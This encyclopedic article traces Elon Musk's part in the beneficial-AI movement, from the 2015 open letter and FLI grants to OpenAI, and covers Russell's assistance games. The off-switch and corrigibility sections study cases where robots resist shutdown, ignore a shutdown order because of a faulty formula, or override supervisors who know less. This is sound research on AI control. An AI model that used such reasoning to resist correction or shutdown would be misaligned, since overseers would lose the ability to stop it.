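# Elon Musk and the effort to make AI beneficial

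## How beneficial AI became a research programme, and where Musk came in

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence whose development and use leave humanity better off. Since about 2015 the phrase has also referred to a research and funding effort with that aim, started by a fairly small group of academics, AI developers and wealthy donors. One of the donors was Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He paid for the field's first open grant competition, helped to found OpenAI, and signed several public letters about the dangers of AI. People who agree that advanced AI could go badly wrong still disagree about whether all this has made a good outcome more likely. Musk gave them reason to disagree in 2023, when he signed a call to pause the largest AI projects and, a few months later, launched a company to compete with them.

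Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary among developers and forecasters. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future where people survive but no longer have a say in what happens.

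Designing AI is cognitive work, so a system that did it well enough could help build a better system, which could in turn help build a better one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It might widen the gap between machines and people faster than anyone could check the machines' goals. Until shortly before Musk became involved, most of the people who worried about this worked outside computer science.

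### The road to 2015

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, asked a panel of leading computer scientists to consider the long-term effects of their work. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, partly for the symbolism, since molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The panel advised researchers to explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. It also wanted more work on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce surprises, but saw no emergency. The chairs remarked that AI scientists found the pace of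 their field somewhat disappointing.

In the slides for his January 2015 talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, one of those chairs, recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action" and said that many researchers had since changed their minds. His main reason was that machine perception had started to work. For decades AI researchers had built methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply perceptual input, but nothing did until neural networks. The core ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman added, as an aside, that nobody had predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This weakens the 2009 verdict, because the experts who called radical outcomes unlikely had also failed to foresee the next five years of their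 own field.

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more capable than people would, for almost any goal, find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so it would be dangerous even if it were indifferent to humans rather than malicious. In March that year, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

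### Musk's first steps

Musk's involvement began with investments in DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in January 2014, and Vicarious, an American one. When CNBC's presenters asked him about Vicarious that June, he said that he was not looking for a return, but liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. A presenter then asked which dangers he could do something about, and he said, "I don't know." He answered a suggestion that people could always escape to Mars by saying that the AI would follow them there pretty quickly.

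*Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, records the exchange. The forum's readers had been discussing the subject for years, and they were not especially impressed. One could not see how owning shares would help unless companies tell investors things they keep from others. Another objected that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, so Musk was funding what he feared, whatever his intentions. Critics later raised the same objection about OpenAI and xAI. Musk could not watch DeepMind as an investor for long, because Google bought the company. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a quarrel about AI in which, by Musk's account, Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist".

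His public warnings grew sharper over the rest of the year. On 3 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message that day, which Pasick (2014) reprinted in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, he said he hoped humans were not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.) In October he told students at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that its developers were "summoning the demon". He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulatory oversight. He had joined the advisory board of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded, several months before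 the talk (CSER, *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*).

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought several dozen people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, at Tallinn's expense. The guests included the three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who co-founded OpenAI later that year. Economists and lawyers came too, as did Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years outside academia warning about superintelligence. The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade anyone to repeat a speaker's words without permission.

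Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon, alongside Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". One of the organisers' questions for the session was "What can we do now to maximize the probability of a positive outcome?", according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

Selman acknowledged in his slides for the session that although more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, they had not agreed on what to do. He thought the field might unite behind a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed the other technologies. He preferred safeguards within the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that would monitor them as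 they ran.

A broad group could sign a request for research. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drafted a four-paragraph open letter with a longer list of research priorities attached. In the letter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and could help to end disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The priorities ranged from economics and law to computer security and formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as specified.

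Signatories did not have to accept a date for AGI or stop doing anything, and the word "risk" does not appear in the letter. Tegmark sought and found common ground between people who feared extinction and people, such as Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that press coverage of the dangers was maligning the field. Etzioni signed, and so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A signature is therefore good evidence that a researcher thought this work was worth doing, but poor evidence of what he or she believed about extinction.

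According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, along with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The total soon passed 5,000 and later 8,000. FLI's online counter now stands at 11,251.

Musk announced his donation on 15 January. "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M to support research," he said of the letter's signatories in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). FLI was to run a worldwide competition for the grants. Most of the money would go to technical AI research, and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

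### What it means to make a good outcome likelier

The question put to Musk's session has an exact meaning, and people often lose it in argument. To say that some effort raises the probability of a good outcome is to compare two chances:

gain = P(good outcome | effort) − P(good outcome | no effort)

The first term is the chance that things go well if the effort takes place. The second, the counterfactual, is the chance that they would go well without the donation, company or letter in question.

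As a hypothetical example, AI might have an 80% chance of turning out well without a grant programme and an 80.1% chance with it. If the bad outcome is the death of eight billion people, that difference of a tenth of a percentage point is worth eight million lives in expectation, which is why donors with this outlook will pay for very small improvements. But the difference is far too small for anybody to observe. Nobody could judge the programme by the outcome, because a good future was likely anyway and a disaster would not show that the programme had been a mistake.

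Musk did not start the field. Horvitz and Selman had asked for work on verifying complex systems in 2009. In 2015 Tallinn had already paid for the conference, and Russell, Tegmark and Dewey wrote the letter. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had been pushing for such research, credited the research's new standing partly to Bostrom's book and the institute's own programme. Musk's contribution that January should be measured by what his $10 million and his fame added beyond what other donors would have supplied without him, allowing for how much later they would have supplied it.

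The gain can also be negative. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that the rival company Anthropic had then spun out of it, and that the knock-on effects had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He was conceding that an effort to improve the odds had a large effect he did not want, though whether acceleration is harmful is a separate question.

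### Musk's odds, and why nobody can check them

Musk did not put a number on the risk from AI in 2014, but he did ten years later. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%, as reported in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. That October he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was most likely going to be great, with a chance that "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that his company xAI was raising billions at the time. In September 2026 Axios listed his estimate as around 20%.

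The transcript of the July 2026 interview does not support including it in this series, though it is sometimes included. The interviewer offered Musk the old range twice. The first time, he answered that the risk was "not zero", and the second time, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He said he had decided to look on the bright side.

These figures do not all describe the same event. "End humanity" is narrower than "goes bad", and neither remark included a timeframe. People in the field call such an estimate p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios found that some of them use it for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure such as 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", even among specialists. Outsiders hear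 it as a measured rate, like the failure rate of an aeroplane.

A clearer definition would not make the number testable. Anyone can check a weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred different days, because it should rain on about twenty of them. Humanity's first encounter with superintelligence has no earlier trials and cannot be repeated, so estimates of its risk can't be checked this way. If people come through it safely, that would not prove an estimate of 20% or 2% wrong. It would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.98 to 0.80). If they do not, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates with the outcome.

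Hinton has said that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In pre-trial testimony in December 2025, Russell said that people should want confidence that the risk is no worse than background risks such as asteroids. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "I can't say where the other widely quoted risk estimates come from."

Musk's dated forecasts are easier to check. In Riyadh he expected AI to do anything a human can within a year or two, and to match all humans combined perhaps three years after that, which would be 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 he thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, or around 2031. The two milestones are roughly the same, so his date slipped by two or three years in under two years. That is some reason to give his timing less weight, but it doesn't show whether 20% is too high or too low.

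The gain from any of his efforts is the difference between two such numbers, and the uncertainty in each is far larger than any plausible difference. Arguments about his record therefore have to rest on more immediate evidence, such as who received the money, whether someone else would have paid, and how competitors responded. The latest of the many things to judge is a proposal he made in that same July interview. Fortune reported that he suggested the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks and review one another's most advanced models before release.

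| Date | What Musk backed | His part |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI | Signed it |
| January 2015 | FLI's research grants | Pledged $10 million |
| 2015 to 2018 | OpenAI, at first a nonprofit laboratory | Co-founded and funded it, then left |
| January 2017 | FLI's Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar, which produced a set of principles | Took part |
| 2017 | Neuralink, a brain-implant company | Presented it publicly as a response to AI |
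| 2018 | FLI letter calling for laws against lethal autonomous weapons | Signed it |
| March 2023 | FLI letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 | Signed it |
| 2023 | xAI, maker of the Grok chatbot | Founded it |
| April 2026 | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Plaintiff; the trial opened on 28 April |
| July 2026 | Review of frontier models by rival companies | Proposed it |

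## What "beneficial AI" means

Musk backed two ideas of beneficial AI in 2015. In January he signed an open letter calling for machines that do what people want them to do. In December he helped launch OpenAI, whose founders said they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole. A machine that carried out a dictator's orders would fit the first idea, because it does what somebody wants, but not the second. The claim that a grant or a company served beneficial AI is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which idea is meant.

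### The 2015 agenda

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark developed the January letter's idea in the research agenda that the Future of Life Institute published with it. They wrote that AI research had so far focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". A route-finding algorithm, for instance, works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. They wanted researchers to take responsibility for the purpose as well. Two years later, the same point appeared in the first Asilomar principle, which contrasts beneficial intelligence with undirected intelligence.

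"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls for AI that is both beneficial to society and robust, meaning that people can count on the benefits. A diagnostic program that helps most patients but fails unpredictably is beneficial without being robust. Much of the paper's discussion of benefit is about economics and law: which jobs machines will take first, whether automation will concentrate income in fewer hands, who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether GDP per head will still measure anything useful in a heavily automated economy.

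The agenda did not depend on human-level AI being close. The three authors thought a non-negligible chance of success would justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire.

They divided robustness into four problems, each of them a different way for a system to let people down:

- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers wrote down. Engineers had already done this for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Learning systems are harder, because they work in surroundings that their designers only partly know.
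- Validity concerns whether the designers wrote down the right properties.
- Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means that people can still correct the system once it is running, if it turns out that they built it wrong.

Control looked hardest over the long term because, as Bostrom argued, almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it doesn't resist correction.

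### Why a proof of correctness does not prove benefit

A verification theorem typically states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still do harm even if the theorem is sound, for example when φ is false. A car proved to stop in time on dry roads may not do so on ice.

Sometimes ψ is wrong, as in an example from Russell's textbook that he and his co-authors used in the agenda. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best plan is to suck up the dirt, dump it on the floor and suck it up again. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, ten rounds count as a kilogram, though the floor is no cleaner than it was after the first. An engineer could correctly prove that the program maximises the dirt collected.

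The agenda proposes specifying a clean floor instead, which is better, but a more capable machine might keep the floor clean by keeping people out of the room. To prove that it won't, someone would first have to formally specify everything people care about in a room. Russell and his co-authors conceded that nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check a specification against. Even if someone supplied one, a proof that ψ implies the definition would not show that the definition was right.

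### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Russell's later name for his own programme, "provably beneficial" AI, is therefore a little surprising. The phrase appears in the title of a set of his slides on FLI's website, Russell (2017), *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. He got round the difficulty by proposing that the machine's task be to serve human wants that it does not yet know, so designers don't have to specify those wants and write them in as the objective.

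In the usual approach to AI, people define an objective and a machine optimises it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model. He thinks it works for puzzles and board games but is a mistake almost everywhere else, because people can't state their objectives completely. He points out that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives a present-day example from social media, where algorithms designed to maximise clicks can learn to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

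He proposed three principles to replace the standard model in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

"Preferences" here covers how a person would choose between whole futures, including uncertain ones. "What people do" covers commands, requests and permissions, as well as what people make and what they leave alone. On this view, a request for coffee is evidence that somebody would like coffee, not an objective to pursue regardless of the consequences.

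An assistance game, earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a mathematical version of the principles. In the simplest version, a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows how actions determine it. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the person might value and revises these probabilities as the two interact. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers someone's goals by watching them act as they normally would. In an assistance game, the person may also act differently because the robot is there, for example by doing a task slowly to teach it. The robot gains by asking questions before it acts.

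### The off-switch game

Many AI researchers have answered worries about control by saying that people can always switch a machine off. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replied that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that. Even without a wish to live, it would have a reason to prevent being switched off if that would make it fail to achieve its objective.

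He and three colleagues had by then examined the problem formally. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action without knowing how much the action is worth to the person it serves. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

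Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the person always judges rightly, then

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth more because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The difference of 4 is the robot's incentive to leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative when the person is fully rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The proof doesn't assume that the robot is obedient. The switch is valuable to the robot because the person's decision carries information about what the person wants. If the robot could get no more information, the 60–40 gamble would be equivalent to a guaranteed 2, and the robot would act.

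People make mistakes, however. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, she blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through:

deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

This is better than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the threshold falls to 0.01.

| | Robot 60% sure | Robot 99% sure |
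|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9.8 |
| Defer, person never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer, person errs 1% of the time | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Defer, person errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.9 |
| Defer, person errs 40% of the time | 2 | 5.9 |
| Defer, person decides by coin toss | 1 | 4.9 |

Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be.

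### Objections and replies

The off-switch result has the same form as the verification theorems of the 2015 agenda: if assumptions φ hold, then ψ follows. But φ now describes a person and the robot's beliefs about that person, as well as the environment. Critics have mostly argued that these assumptions will be false.

Human error is the most obvious reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised it with the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want that car to show the child an off switch. The car is right to disregard the toddler, but the same calculation would lead a robot that regarded adults as toddlers to disregard them too. Russell replies that machines will have to learn how people make mistakes. If a machine watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational, it would conclude that the player wanted to lose.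 To avoid such errors, it needs a model of human thinking and its limits, which he presents as an open research problem.

The 2016 calculations assumed that the person makes errors less often as more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption as typically unrealistic. It worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics are enough to determine that choice.

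Misplaced certainty does more damage than human error, as the right-hand column of the table shows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure what a person wants and also knows that the person is irrational. At 99% certainty, even a perfect supervisor adds only 0.1, so a small disadvantage to waiting would cancel the benefit. A robot that learns will usually grow more certain and so defer less over time, which is fine if it has learned the right thing.

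A robot has more reason to defer to a person when the possible loss is large. If a robot is 99% sure of a gain of 10 but sees a 1% chance of losing 500, acting at once has an expected value of 4.9. The robot does better to defer to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. This works only if the robot recognises the size of the possible loss.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then be unable to pick out useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, and that extra deference reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose among. Russell argues that the robot's uncertainty should match what it actually doesn't know. Since nobody can specify human preferences completely, a machine that is certain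 of them is mistaken, but this doesn't tell an engineer how to prevent the mistake.

The hardest objection to answer is that the designers may have unknowingly given the robot a wrong model of preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal odds, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign for a minus, in which case the robot computes +54 where the true value is −50. The person sees the danger and orders the robot to shut down. The robot treats the order as evidence about her preferences, but its faulty formula values the risky action at 2 or more whatever she prefers, so it takes the action anyway. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases add.

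Carey's robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as Russell's second principle requires, but it has no doubt about the formula. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders fixes the problem in this game, and a careful person can then expect a payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route around the state in which the button works, the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't help either. A large reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong, and with the simplest version of an exactly compensating reward, its choice depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises its total reward. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system is faulty. He thought such a system could be designed within Russell's framework.

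Russell partly concedes the point by attaching a condition to one of the framework's main results. He says that the robot's value to humans is never negative "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its starting beliefs. The support is the set of possibilities to which the robot gives any probability at all. Bayes' rule multiplies a starting probability by the weight of the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there. The remedy is to start with beliefs broad enough to include the truth. Carey had already argued that reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable, and that any shortcuts would themselves have to be free of bugs. He seems to be right, because people want an off switch for exactly the case in which the designers have made an error they don't know about.

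*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to players with private information and found that even a robot that shares the person's goals can have reason to resist shutdown. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has read a whole codebase and knows of possible failures that its supervisor can't see. If the agent is right, overriding her helps her, but she may not be able to tell a helpful override from a dangerous one. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

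Large assistance games were also too hard to solve until recently. *The Oversight Game* credits a 2025 system called Assistance Zero with the first scalable method for solving them. Its makers demonstrated it in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Most chatbot makers have used a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. The chatbot is then optimising a fixed score, so much of Russell's complaint about the standard model still applies. In 2022 he thought it likely that the field would move back, within a decade, towards modular systems built on logic and probability, which are easier to analyse. The leading systems are still large neural networks.

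### OpenAI's "benefits all of humanity"

OpenAI's founders defined beneficial AI by who gains from it. In their launch post of December 2015, they said the new laboratory would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return. In April 2018, after Musk had left the board, OpenAI published a charter that gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with a rival in certain circumstances. Courts were later asked to decide whether any of these statements legally bind OpenAI.

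"Humanity as a whole" and "all of humanity" differ slightly in meaning. Suppose AGI doubled the incomes of seven billion people and left another billion without a livelihood. Humanity as a whole might well be better off, but the benefit would not have reached all of humanity. Taken literally, the 2018 wording sets a standard that probably no major technology has met. The intended meaning was more likely that the gains should be widely shared, which fits the clause about concentrated power.

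Neither document says what the benefit should be measured against. A developer that compares its AGI with a world without AGI must show that the gains exceed the dangers. If it instead assumes that a careless rival would otherwise build AGI first, it can count even a fairly dangerous system as beneficial.

Russell's definition concerns how a machine behaves towards the people it serves, so engineers can test at least parts of it before release. No test of a model could establish whether it meets OpenAI's definition, which concerns what happens to the world. Russell acknowledges that a machine could meet his definition and the world could still go wrong. Someone who wanted to take over the world could build a machine without the safeguards, and he is not optimistic about preventing this, given how badly people have done at containing malicious software. He also fears that people will let helpful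 machines run civilisation until people can no longer manage without them. The machines might offer to step back, but people may prefer to avoid the effort and choose designs that are slightly more helpful than is good for them.

### Safe, aligned, responsible and "for good"

People often use "beneficial" interchangeably with several related words. Sometimes this loses little meaning, but a system can have any of the properties those words describe without being beneficial, and vice versa.

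A system is safe if it is unlikely to hurt anybody, which is different from being beneficial. The 2015 agenda imagined self-driving cars that halve the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, and remarked that their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Such cars would be very beneficial, but few people would call them safe if they still killed 20,000 people a year. A robot vacuum cleaner that never leaves its dock is safe but does no good. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish a narrower idea, existential safety, which concerns only the survival of the human species. They warn that a safety technique that works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people false confidence.

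An aligned system pursues what the people it serves want or value. Critch and Krueger tell a story in which this still turns out badly. Alice runs a small business and writes a blog about her work. Her competitors hire firms to tune their blogs for search engines, so she hires one to do her layout. Later she lets it choose her headlines, and eventually it writes the whole blog by imitating more successful companies. If AI systems did that work, each might serve its own customer faithfully, but Alice would still have lost the writing she used to do herself and gained no lasting advantage over competitors who had done the same.

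"Responsible" usually describes the conduct of developers. Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Now, Later, and Lasting* when they call for global norms for responsible AI practices, and they use "the common good" for the result they hope for. A company could act responsibly in this sense, passing its audits, publishing its methods and obeying the law, and still sell a gambling app that gets better every month at keeping people playing. A student who releases a translation tool without testing it has been irresponsible, even if the tool ends up helping thousands of refugees.

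"AI for good" describes a choice of purpose, such as curing disease or relieving poverty. A program that screens for tuberculosis in poor clinics has an excellent purpose, but it can still leave patients worse off than they were without it if its developers trained it on scans from rich hospitals and it misses cases. Warehouse software that makes food cheaper may do more good, though people are unlikely to call it "AI for good".

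### Whose benefit counts

Russell's first principle refers to human preferences as if everyone had the same ones. Russell knows they don't, and one of the open problems he lists is how a machine should act when people's interests conflict.

The obvious method, adding up the effects on everyone, requires an ethical decision about how much one person's loss weighs against another's gain. If an action is worth +10 to Ann and −4 to Ben, the total is +6. But in decision theory, these numbers summarise each person's own choices and have no common unit. Ben's numbers would describe his behaviour equally well if they were all tripled, but the total would then be −2. A machine that learns only from behaviour, as the third principle describes, can't determine how to weigh Ben's loss against Ann's gain.

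Other conflicts remain even with an agreed scale. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and the economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving such preferences out of the total. Many people want to be richer than their neighbours, but not everyone can be. Preferences also change over a lifetime. Russell wonders whether a machine in 2022 should serve a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035 or some average of the two. If it serves the later preferences, it might gradually change the person to make them easier to please.

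Disagreement also undermines the off switch. In the worked example, the robot learns from the person's decision because it serves her interests. Suppose it serves the public instead, and its owner always judges her own interests correctly, but they clash with the public's in a random 30% of cases. For the public, that is the same as an error rate of 0.3, and deferring to her is worth 3. If the interests clash half the time, deferring is worth only 1, while acting at once is worth 2. A robot built to benefit all of humanity would then have a reason to ignore its owner, which hardly anyone who worries about control would want.

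Critch and Krueger consider spreading control among many people, so that no one person commands the whole system. They note that participants might shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless, and that the power to threaten a shutdown is easy to abuse once society depends on the system. They also suggest research on machines that learn the terms of a social contract, meaning the rules and institutions that already let people who disagree live together. A self-driving car does a little of this when it protects its own passenger and still gives way to others. This approach avoids comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but it carries over whatever is unfair in the existing rules.

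Much of the formal work from 2025 and 2026 considers only one person. *The Oversight Game* sets aside what the person wants and studies when she should step in. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) drops the assumption that she can rank every pair of options. A person with incomplete preferences may be unable to say whether she prefers a certain career or a certain family life, without being indifferent between them. Non-Archimedean utilities allow for goods that no quantity of something else can replace.

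These ideas could also apply to groups. If some people prefer A and others prefer B, the group as a whole has no ranking of the two, and a cautious machine could act only where everyone's preferences agree. It would cause very little harm, but it would rarely act on contested questions.

Other researchers have applied voting theory. At a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris in February 2025, Evi Micha presented linear social choice, an approach that treats training a model on many people's judgements as a kind of election and tests whether the training method meets economists' conditions for fair voting rules. One condition is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model should rank it higher. This approach can show that a developer is combining people's judgements badly. But the developer still chooses whom to ask and can't ask people who are not yet born, although the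 charter's "all of humanity" presumably includes them.

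## Fund independent researchers: the 2015 grants

In 2014, an academic who wanted to study how people could keep control of a superintelligent machine had almost nowhere to apply for money. Research agencies and companies mostly funded work to make AI more capable, and the people who worried about its long-term dangers relied on a few donors. Musk's first large-scale effort to make AI beneficial was to pay independent researchers to work on the problem.

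Supporters of this approach argue that small sums were valuable because the field was neglected. The first people to enter a field can pick the most important questions that nobody has tried, so $2 million a year buys more in a neglected field than in one that already spends billions. Early safety research was also cheap, since it needed salaries and travel more than data centres. In the call for proposals in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Future of Life Institute asked for research that "would otherwise go unperformed due to lack of available resources".

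Supporters also expected well-known academics to make the subject respectable. A doctoral student who chose superintelligence as her thesis topic in 2014 took a career risk. If professors at Stanford and Berkeley won peer-reviewed grants for this work and published it at the usual conferences, students could choose the topic more safily, and other funders might follow. Funders use the term "field-building" for spending meant to draw people and institutions into a research area, beyond the results of each project. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the competition offered the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

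Companies already had good reasons to pay for faster AI development. University researchers had no product to rush to market, and they could publish their results for every developer to use. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Jaan Tallinn compared AI to a rocket, whose builders begin by maximising acceleration but also need to steer once it picks up speed.

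GiveWell considered the biggest risk of such a grant to be that the research might prove useless. Nobody knew how advanced AI would work, so nobody could tell which approach would matter, and GiveWell therefore welcomed a wide range of projects. On this view, a donor can accept many failures if a few projects succeed or bring in people who do better work later.

### How FLI chose the projects

In January 2015, FLI publicly called for research proposals, which reviewers would judge against each other. It planned to award about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in this first round. Teams at universities and other nonprofits could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years. FLI also offered up to about $2 million for a new research centre on AI policy.

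Projects had to make AI more robust or more beneficial, not just more capable. FLI added that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American computer science, and vice versa. So it tried to pay only for work that other funders would turn down. Full proposals had to list all of the applicants' current and pending grants, which gave reviewers some way to check this.

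The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first asked applicants for only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV, due on 1 March. It then invited selected applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May, with up to 15 pages on the research. Outside experts were to review these in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. According to its *2015 Annual Report*, about 300 applicants had asked for a total of $105 million, more than 17 times the planned budget.

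One of the reviewers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that GiveWell had helped to set up and that was considering adding its own money. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, its staff recalled that Amodei argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten went through and four won grants. The staff had the impression, though they were not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. If they were right, about one in nine of all the winning projects would not have been funded without him.

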